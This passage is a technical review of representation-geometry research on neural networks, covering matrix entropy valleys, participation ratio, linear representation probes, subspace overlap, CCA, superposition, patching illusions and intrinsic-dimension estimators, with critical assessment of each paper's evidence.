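Skean and colleagues applied matrix entropy to the tokens of a single prompt, with one token per row and the rows left uncentred. In Pythia-410M, a language model that predicts text from left to right, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The drop was deeper in larger Pythia models. BERT, which reads a whole passage at once, kept a high entropy throughout, and in Mamba, which uses a different architecture, entropy varied less across layers. An image model that predicts patches one after another also showed a drop and recovery. Skean and colleagues concluded that sequential prediction makes a model filter out information in its middle layers. They also found that middle layers outperformed the final layer on nearly all of 32 text-embedding tasks, by 2% to 16% on average.

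Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a simpler cause, which is that the first token of the prompt often has an enormous activation in the middle layers. Let $M$ be that activation's squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' activations. Projecting every activation onto the first token's direction captures at least $M$, so the largest direction's share of the total squared length is at least $M/(M+R)$. If the first of 100 tokens has an activation a thousand times as long as each of the others, that share exceeds 99.99%, and entropy is close to zero whatever the other 99 tokens encode.

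They tested this by removing the first layer's MLP contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed about as long as the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up the large activation in more than one stage, and the valley disappeared only when the researchers removed every stage.

This is good evidence about what causes the valley, but much weaker evidence for Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' further claim that compression explains why middle layers produce good embeddings. A single token vector with a very large norm lowers the entropy of the whole matrix even if the other tokens stay as varied as before. The valley and the best embeddings may occur at similar depths without one causing the other.

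Choosing different rows for the matrix can reverse the pattern across layers. Chun and colleagues used the last token of each sentence, which excludes the first token, and centred the matrix. They found that the participation ratio in Llama 3 rose towards the middle layers and then fell. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), by contrast, reports that matrix entropy in Llama 3.1 8B starts high, drops, and climbs to a peak around layer 27. Anyone claiming that "middle layers compress" therefore needs to specify which tokens the matrix included and whether it was centred.

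### Does effective dimension predict accuracy?

The broadest positive result comes from Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. Yadav computed the participation ratio in 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, with accuracies from 58% to 86%. Classifiers with a higher participation ratio in the last layer before the output tended to be more accurate. The relationship became stronger after controlling for the logarithm of the parameter count, with a partial correlation of 0.75.

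That figure comes from feeding the networks CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet images, the partial correlation was 0.67. The analysis also controlled only for parameter count. The families differ in width, training recipe and age, any of which could affect both accuracy and the spectrum. The number of layers, for example, had a partial correlation with accuracy of 0.61 on ImageNet. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so the 52 models provide less evidence than 52 independent observations would.

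Yadav's second measure is total compression, the logarithm of the last layer's participation ratio divided by the first layer's. More accurate classifiers had lower values, with a partial correlation of about −0.7. Since they also had higher participation ratios in the last layer, the first layer's must have risen even faster with accuracy. So total compression partly reflects how the network first processes pixels, which depends heavily on architecture.

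Yadav ran 15 decoder language models (models that generate text one token at a time) on 2,000 news articles, without training them to classify anything, and reports a correlation of 0.69 between total compression and "representation quality". Quality here means the last layer's participation ratio, not accuracy, and the formula for compression already includes that ratio. The published values imply that the first layer's participation ratio is between 2.1 and 4.1 in every model, so compression is close to the logarithm of the last layer's ratio. The two should therefore correlate whether or not either is related to performance. The correlation calculated from the 15 published pairs is 0.93, not 0.69.

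To test for causation, Yadav trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the activations just before the classifier. The participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 across all networks and noise levels. Most of the drop came from DenseNet121, which lost 75.7 percentage points. ResNet18 lost 1.5 points, even though its participation ratio rose from 9.8 to 228.8. Four kinds of noise gave similar correlations in ResNet18.

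Adding noise to activations can't show whether the eigenvalue spectrum affects a classifier's accuracy, because noise both changes the spectrum and moves individual activations across the classifier's decision boundaries. Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every unit turns each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ into $\lambda_i+\sigma^2$, which makes the spectrum more even. With $\sigma^2=10$, the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 become 14, 12, 11 and 11, and the participation ratio rises from 2.91 to 3.96. But accuracy would fall even if the spectrum had no influence, because activations would still cross the decision boundaries. Using other kinds of noise doesn't remove this confound.

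The change of coordinates from the previous section is a cleaner intervention because it isolates the effect of the spectrum. If every direction has some variance, we can whiten the activations before the final classifier and fold the inverse into the classifier's weights. The participation ratio then rises to its maximum, the width of the layer, and every prediction stays the same. Rotating the activations at random without adjusting the classifier would ruin the accuracy but leave the participation ratio unchanged. So at that layer, the participation ratio has no causal effect on accuracy independent of the weights applied to the activations. It could still be a useful symptom of good training, and the 52-model comparison can support no more than that.

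Yadav also projected the activations onto their leading principal components. ResNet18's accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of the original with nine of the 512 components, but fell about three points with eight. Yadav describes this as improving the geometry, but accuracy didn't improve. The centred averages of ten classes span at most nine directions, so the results fit a more modest explanation, that the classifier barely uses the other directions.

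### How training changes the spectrum

The training objective affects the form of the spectrum as well as its spread. Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2026), in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, found power-law spectra in networks trained by self-supervision, meaning without human labels, but the power law disappeared after fine-tuning on a specific task. In human visual cortex, they found power laws in most areas of the ventral stream, which handles object recognition, but not in certain higher areas. They conclude that the geometry depends on what a system is computing. A line can still be fitted to a spectrum that isn't a power law, but its slope, which gives the exponent, doesn't describe that spectrum.

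Li and colleagues tracked effective rank and the exponent through the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia language models, using the final activation for each of about 15,000 text sequences. While the training loss fell steadily, effective rank collapsed early on, when the models produced repetitive text, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. As effective rank grew, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly when effective rank later shrank.

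These are correlations between quantities that change over the same training run, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't establish causation. A small linear model gives a partial explanation. It went through the same three phases when some classes were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Removing either condition eliminated the final contraction. Language models meet both conditions, because words differ greatly in frequency and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in the representation. But the small model has no attention or nonlinear layers, so it shows only that these conditions can be enough to produce the three phases.

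The spectrum keeps changing after pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After that last stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. Li and colleagues suggest that a lower effective rank reflects a narrower range of solutions. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only one model family and a few training stages.

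Effective rank can also fall when a model is simply forgetting. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on time series, and the model's effective rank on text, averaged over layers, dropped from about 165 to 25 as it got worse at predicting text. During fine-tuning, effective rank rose in the middle layers but fell in the early and late ones.

Papers use the same names for the spectra of weights, but these are different from the spectra of representations. *GRRR* (2026) found that post-training barely alters the singular values of a model's weight matrices, even when the model's behaviour changes. *Structure Over Scale* measured the effective rank of the weight updates in LoRA, a method that limits each update to a chosen maximum rank. A run with an effective rank of 13.8 worked, while runs with 9.7 and 18.0 collapsed, so no single threshold separates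 the successful run from the collapsed ones.

Li and colleagues also tested whether high-variance directions matter most. They removed the ten largest principal directions from six language models and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.9%, and no model lost more than about one percentage point. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to between 15.5% and 23.2%, no better than guessing. Keeping the top 50 gave at most 33%. Yadav's image classifiers still worked after losing nearly all of their low-variance directions, but these language models did not, so a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much a network depends on it.

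## Directions and subspaces: how many a concept uses and how far they overlap

Variance is a poor guide to which directions a network depends on, so many researchers start from a concept and look for the directions that represent it. They usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The classic evidence is that, in word vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". How often such analogies hold depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GloVe word vectors solved 75% of one set of analogies but under 30% of a larger set.

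One counterexample would refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are linearly represented. The weak version applies to only some concepts, so any failure can count as an exception and no result can refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one concept at a time, in a specified model, layer and set of inputs. The concept is linearly represented in that setting if some linear map predicts it from the activations with an error below a specified tolerance. Showing that the model also uses this representation requires an intervention.

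The result can depend on how researchers define the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't multiply together.

### Means, probes and principal components

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations separately with and without the concept, then subtract one average from the other. The weight vector of a linear probe gives another direction. PCA can return several directions, such as the leading components of the average activations for each value of a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) states the subspace version of the hypothesis, that some linear subspace contains all the information about a concept.

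These methods can give very different directions. Suppose two equally common classes each have the covariance from the introduction's example, with variance 4.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), and their means differ by (1, 0). The difference of means points along (1, 0). If the classes are Gaussian, the best linear probe has weights proportional to $C^{-1}(1,0)^{\top}$, or (2.5, −2), which is 39° to one side of the difference of means. The first principal component of the combined cloud is 43° to the other side, so it is almost at right angles to the probe.

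The probe uses the second unit to cancel noise that both units share. Its weights are for measuring the concept, while the difference of means shows how activations move when the concept changes. Yao and colleagues point out that under a change of coordinates $A$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$ but probe weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. Researchers still often steer with probe weights. In this example, the variance within each class along the probe's direction is 0.55, near the minimum of 0.5, so even a modest push in that direction moves an activation outside the usual range.

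Steering also usually adds the same vector regardless of the starting activation. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that activation space is too curved for this. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates, then measured the ratio of the shortest path along the learned surface to the straight-line distance between the compressed points. The ratio was often far from 1, but that alone doesn't show curvature, because the scale of the compressed coordinates is arbitrary. For example, a flat surface that the decoder enlarges twofold has a ratio of 2. Their finding that steering along a curved path outperformed straight-line steering in two small language models is better evidence.

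### Principal angles and a fair baseline

Two directions have one angle between them, but two $m$-dimensional subspaces have $m$ principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases for the subspaces, the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $U^{\top}V$ are the cosines of these angles. A common overlap score is their mean square,

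$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The floor and a wall of a room share one line and are otherwise at right angles, so their overlap is 1/2.

Two random $m$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $m/d$. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$, and the part of the vector inside a fixed $m$-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of $m/d$. This holds for each basis vector of a random subspace, and therefore for the overlap. For 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the expected overlap is 10/4,096, or about 0.0024. For two random planes in three dimensions it is 2/3, which is more than the overlap of 1/2 between a floor and a wall.

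Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, also derived the spread around this value. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the standard deviation is about 0.0003, so an overlap of 0.01 is more than 20 standard deviations above chance.

Overlap above the random baseline may only show that activations don't fill the space evenly. Suppose all the variance is spread equally over 100 of the 4,096 directions. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces within those 100 directions overlap by 0.1 on average, even if they come from unrelated concepts. That is about forty times the baseline for random subspaces of the full space.

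For single directions, the fairer baseline follows from the participation ratio. If $x$ and $y$ are independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance $C$, then

$$\frac{E[(x^{\top}y)^2]}{E[\lVert x\rVert^2]\,E[\lVert y\rVert^2]}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

With a participation ratio of 48, the cosine between unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.14, rather than 0.016. Shuffling the concept's labels and recomputing the difference of means produces approximately this kind of unrelated direction, and the same shuffling works for probes and subspaces.

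Yamagiwa and colleagues studied weights instead of activations, comparing the 64-dimensional subspaces that GPT-2's attention heads read from and write to. Even the type of pairing closest to chance had a noticeably different spread from the random baseline, and they recommend building baselines from the observed weights.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Principal angles can only be measured between subspaces of the same activation space. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can compare representations from different activation spaces because it compares the columns of their activation matrices. Each column lists one unit's responses to the same $n$ inputs, so it is a point in $n$ dimensions whatever the layer's width. The column space contains every list of values that a linear readout of the layer could produce on those inputs.

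CCA finds the pair of readouts, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search among readouts uncorrelated with those already found. When the columns are centred, the correlation between two readouts is the cosine of the angle between them, so the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spaces. We can compute these cosines as the singular values of $Q_X^{\top}Q_Y$, where $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the column spaces.

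An invertible linear map of the units doesn't change the column space, so CCA has the invariance that Kornblith and colleagues criticised. CCA can also give high correlations by chance. With a thousand photographs, centring leaves the columns in a 999-dimensional space. If two layers have 512 units each and one layer is pure noise, the mean squared correlation is still about 512/999, or 0.51. At least 25 of the correlations equal exactly 1, because two 512-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space share at least 25 dimensions.

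SVCCA, which Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces each representation to its leading principal directions and then applies CCA. Keeping 50 directions per layer lowers the chance level in this example to 0.05. Yao and colleagues object that the truncation destroys CCA's invariance, since stretching a minor direction can make it a leading one. Given the problems that invariance causes, losing some of it is arguably an improvement, but SVCCA's results then depend on the units' scales and on the cutoff.

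### Concepts that need more than one direction

A concept that occupies a plane might be two separate one-dimensional concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, would never be active together. A circular feature meets neither condition. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because a point at the far right must be at mid-height, and rotating the circle doesn't change this.

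Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so two indices measure the degree of reducibility. The separability index is the smallest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between the two parts over all rotations, so a high value is evidence against independence. The mixture index is the largest share of active points that fall within a narrow band around some line, so a low value is evidence against a mixture.

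To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity. An autoencoder needs many neighbouring directions to cover a circle, so those directions should form a cluster. Among 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th on a combination of the two indices. A different combination ranked months 105th. The researchers had already identified these three clusters by eye, and they don't know why they found so few other interpretable ones.

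They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside that plane to its average. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, which is good evidence that the plane represents the day. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems, about what guessing would achieve.

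Lee and colleagues list such circles as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, while Engels and colleagues consider them linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Under Lee and colleagues' proposed definition, an evenly spaced weekday circle is linearly represented, because seven linear scores, one along each day's direction, always identify the right day. The circle does, however, rule out the claim that there is one direction per concept.

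### Fractions of a dimension in a toy model

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues found a case where geometry gives exact numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied small networks that compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h=Wx$, and reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$. Column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. When features are rarely active, the network can store more of them than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. The share of a dimension that a feature gets, its feature dimensionality, is

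$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Features that share space formed regular shapes, for which the formula gives simple fractions when all the vectors have length one.

| Arrangement | Squared cosines with the other features | Sum, including itself | Dimensionality |
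|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 1/4, 1/4 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 0.095, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 | 5/2 | 2/5 |

The features' shares add up to the number of dimensions they occupy together. Two features with shares of 1/2 occupy a line, while three with shares of 2/3 or five with shares of 2/5 occupy a plane. When the researchers varied how often features were active, the shares after training clustered at fractions like these.

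The toy model is unusually easy to analyze because its designers chose the features, so they could sum over all of them, and because the features in the basic experiments were independent and equally important. The model's structure also determines which inner product to use. The network decodes with the transpose of its encoder, so $W_i\cdot W_j$ is exactly how much feature $j$ interferes with the reconstruction of feature $i$. Shearing the hidden space without changing the decoder's form would change the output.

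Nobody has a complete list of a large model's features, and a list from a sparse autoencoder depends on the autoencoder. If the autoencoder splits one isolated feature into three nearly identical directions, each direction has a dimensionality of about 1/3, though the model hasn't changed. Real features also differ in importance and tend to occur together or exclude each other. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained the toy model on two groups of 20 features, with at most one active per group. The model placed the groups in perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each, so the layout depended on which features could be active together as well as on how many there were.

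### Splitting a whole space

Huang and Hahn used this result to divide an entire activation space without choosing concepts in advance. If a subspace holds one group of mutually exclusive features, the points projected into it lie along a few lines and have close neighbours. The points are scattered if the subspace mixes groups. Their method, neighbor distance minimization, rotates the space, splits the coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation to minimise each point's distance to its nearest neighbour within each block. During training it merges blocks whose mutual information stays above a threshold.

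Huang and Hahn found that different subspaces of one GPT-2 layer held the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. They then replaced one subspace at a time with its value from another prompt, to test whether each of five known pieces of information was concentrated in a single subspace. The score runs from 0, when the information is spread evenly across subspaces, to nearly 1, when it is all in one. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clustering sparse autoencoder directions and 0.21 for a random rotation. They chose their method's settings using results on this same test, which probably raised its score.

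In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model recalled a fact from training, and a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected whether it copied a claim from the prompt. These sizes depend on the merging threshold and the starting blocks, so they don't measure how many dimensions the two processes need. The starting blocks had at least 32 dimensions, which is too many to isolate something as small as sentiment. The method also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular.

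### The subspace illusion

Replacing part of an activation can change the output as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use that part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units. The hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The first unit varies with $x$ but is disconnected from the output, the second is connected but dormant because it is always zero, and the third carries $x$ to the output.

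An input of 1 produces the activation (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs, and the intervention used this difference to activate the dormant second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, using sentences about Mary and John visiting a store, in which "John gave a bottle of milk to" should be followed by "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to encode the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, patching reduced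 the preference by 13.5%.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that these are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. Faithful directions can also have a part that later weights ignore. For the toy network's third unit, Wu and colleagues calculate that removing this part cuts the output after patching from 5 to 1.8. But they didn't rescale the remaining vector to length one, as patching along its direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the network's hidden layer can swap the roles of the faithful and illusory directions.

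The GPT-2 evidence is more informative, but its interpretation is also disputed. The patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share this task, so one that consistently shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream, where earlier work had located the name-order signal. Patching it changed the answer 74.8% of the time, and 63.1% after they removed the ignored part.

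## Intrinsic dimension and whether its estimators measure it

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a shape. A curved shape spans more directions than that, so counting directions overstates its complexity. The circle from the introduction spans two directions, but one coordinate, an angle, locates any point on it. Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring activations, and since about 2019 they have plotted the estimates layer by layer and interpreted the curves as stages of processing. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that these curves don't show intrinsic dimension at all. The argument works for convolutional image classifiers but has a gap when applied to language models.

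### How mass grows with radius

Take a point in a cloud and ask what share of the cloud lies within a small distance $r$ of it. On a circle of radius 1 the share is about $r/\pi$, so halving $r$ halves it. Inside the disc of radius 1.41 that has the same covariance, the share is $r^2/2$, so halving $r$ cuts it to a quarter. The exponent of $r$ is the dimension. If $P$ is the probability distribution of the activations and $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, the pointwise dimension at $x$ is

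$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log P(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

In the limit, constants such as $1/\pi$ drop out. Smooth bending does too, because a curve looks straight from close enough. The definition can therefore distinguish the circle from the disc. But nobody can take the limit with a finite sample, since a small enough ball around an activation contains no other activation, so estimators have to use the smallest distances available in the sample.

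### From neighbour distances to a dimension

The most common estimator is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, a ball $t$ times smaller in radius has $t^{-d}$ of the volume, so

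$$\Pr\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>t\right)=t^{-d}\qquad (t\ge 1).$$

The density has cancelled, which is the main attraction of the method. It follows that $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, and the maximum likelihood estimate from $n$ points is

$$\hat d=\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}\right]^{-1}.$$

Facco and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the distribution of the log ratios, after discarding the largest 10% of ratios. They estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a heavy-tailed test set in 20 dimensions, discarding the largest ratios raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

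Enlarging a whole cloud of points doesn't change the estimate, but adding the same amount to near and far distances raises it. For example, if every point had neighbours at distances 10 and 11, the estimate would be $1/\ln(11/10)$, or about 10.5. Doubling both distances, to 20 and 22, leaves the estimate at about 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances instead, giving 20 and 21, raises it to about 20.5.

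Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had proposed a version with more neighbours in 2004, usually called the MLE (for maximum likelihood estimator). With $r_j$ as the distance to the $j$-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

$$\hat d_{\text{MLE}}(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces Gride, which compares a point's distances to two of its neighbours, typically the $k$-th and the $2k$-th. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, the ball of radius $r_k$ contains about half as many points as the ball of radius $r_{2k}$, so it should have about half the volume. That makes $r_{2k}/r_k$ roughly $2^{1/d}$ and the estimate of $d$ roughly $\ln 2/\ln(r_{2k}/r_k)$. The exact version maximises a likelihood in which $(r_k/r_{2k})^d$ follows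 a Beta$(k,k)$ distribution. Setting $k=1$ gives TwoNN, which uses the ratio $r_2/r_1$. A larger $k$ gives an estimate at a larger scale that is less sensitive to noise.

### Scale and sample size

Facco and colleagues showed that the estimated dimension depends on scale. They took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. A subsample of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. As they included more points, neighbours got closer together, the noise began to affect the distances between them, and the estimate rose. They therefore recommend computing the estimate at many sample sizes and looking for a plateau. For images of handwritten 2s, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 with 300 to 500 images and was higher with the full set of 1,032.

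High dimensions cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a ball, the point nearest the centre is typically about 1.4% of the way to the edge in two dimensions, but about 84% of the way in 50 dimensions. The assumption that density is constant out to the second neighbour fails when the neighbourhood extends past the edge of the ball. When Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the MLE on such balls, both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew rapidly as the dimension increased.

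### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). They used about 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and averaged the results over categories. The estimates rose in the early layers, peaked at 100 to 120 in the larger networks, and then fell steadily towards the output. Ansuini and colleagues treat values above about 20 as lower bounds, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

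In the last hidden layer, with about 2,000 images from all categories, the estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet152 to about 25 for AlexNet. More accurate networks had lower estimates (|r| = 0.94). Two controls suggest that the fall in later layers depends on what a network learns. The estimate stayed nearly flat across the layers of an untrained network, and it grew in the second half of the layers of a small network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels.

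Transformers have a similar early peak but differ afterwards. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, averaged each input's activations over its tokens and applied TwoNN. In three sizes of ESM-2, a protein model, the estimated dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, dropped to between 5 and 7 for much of the network, and rose again near the output. In iGPT, which predicts images piece by piece, it peaked at 25 to 32 and fell to about 22, and the two larger versions had another, shallower peak. Inputs of the same kind, such as images with the same label, were most often neighbours after the first peak, where the estimate was low. Valeriani and colleagues therefore propose using the low point to find, without labels, the layer with the most meaningful representation.

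Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They applied Gride to the last token of 20-token passages in five language models of about 7 billion parameters. In four of the models, the main peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to 23. During the peak, probes got worse at recovering surface facts such as sentence length, while probes for grammar and meaning, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, reached close to their best accuracy. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage where the model first forms an abstract representation of the text.

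Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that the peak in intrinsic dimension depends on training and on meaningful input. It grew during the training of Pythia, and it disappeared when they shuffled the words of the text. Their evidence for a link with performance is weaker. Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and the prediction error), but the 15 data points came from only five models, each run on three collections of text. They leave to future work whether the high dimension contributes to language processing.

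So one group associates abstraction with a high estimate and the other with a low one. The two groups studied different kinds of data, and Cheng and colleagues also point to differences in method. Valeriani and colleagues tested whether similar inputs are neighbours, which depends on distances across all directions, but a trained probe can find information in a few directions that barely affect those distances. The two findings could both be correct, so neither the peak nor the low point is a general sign of abstraction.

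### The argument that the estimates don't track dimension

Schulte and Rügamer's argument has three premises.

1. The layers of a neural network are Lipschitz maps. This means that for each layer there is a constant $L$ such that the layer never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of $L$.
2. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension.
3. Estimates of intrinsic dimension rise in the early layers.

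If all three hold, the estimates go up where the true dimension stays the same or falls. They would then rank the layers incorrectly, so the usual defence of a biased estimator, that its ranking may still be correct, would not apply.

The proof of the claim about Lipschitz maps is short. A Lipschitz map $f$ sends every point within $\rho$ of $x$ to a point within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$. The ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ therefore has at least as much probability as the ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$. If the latter has probability $\rho^{d}$, then, because the logarithm of a small radius is negative, the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most

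$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\frac{d\log\rho}{\log\rho+\log L}=d.$$

$\log L$ becomes negligible as $\rho$ shrinks, however large $L$ is. A layer can lower the dimension, for instance by sending a line to one point, but can't raise it. The proof works on one small neighbourhood at a time, so it also covers data that lie on several separate manifolds. Schulte and Rügamer checked whether mixing categories might explain why the estimates rise in image classifiers, and found that they also rose within single ImageNet categories.

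The pointwise dimension of a language model's activations is exactly zero at every layer. The vocabulary is finite and every prompt has finite length, so the possible prompts are countable, and so are the activations they produce at any layer. If an activation occurs with probability $c > 0$, every ball of radius $r$ around it has probability at least $c$. The pointwise dimension is therefore at most the limit of $\log c/\log r$ as $r$ shrinks, which is zero.

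### Whether the premises hold

The usual objection to calling layers Lipschitz is that no single $L$ works for attention on all possible inputs. Attention averages over tokens with weights that depend on products of activations, so when activations are very large, a tiny change can move nearly all the weight from one token to another. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this but reply that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set. That seems to be enough, because current models normalise activations before attention, which bounds them, and the proof needs an $L$ only in a small neighbourhood of each point. Models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks do jump where the choice of subnetworks changes, but the argument still works on either side of the jump.

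The list omits a more problematic assumption, that each representation is a function of the one before it. This is true of the convolutional networks, where the activations include every unit in the layer. It isn't true when researchers record only the last token of a prompt, as Cheng and colleagues and Schulte and Rügamer both do. The last token's activation at one layer depends on all the earlier tokens' activations at the layer before, which aren't recorded.

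Suppose two tokens each carry an independent continuous number, $a$ for the earlier token and $b$ for the last. Before attention, the last token's activation depends only on $b$ and is one-dimensional. If attention copies $a$ into another unit of that activation, the activation becomes $(a,b)$, which is two-dimensional. The true dimension of the recorded activations has increased even though every step is Lipschitz. The theorem bounds this dimension only by that of the whole input sequence, which is also two.

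Schulte and Rügamer measured intrinsic dimension in vision transformers at the CLS token, an extra position that gathers information about the whole image. Before the first attention step, this token has the same activation for every image, so the dimension of its activations is zero. The dimension must rise once the activation varies continuously with the image.

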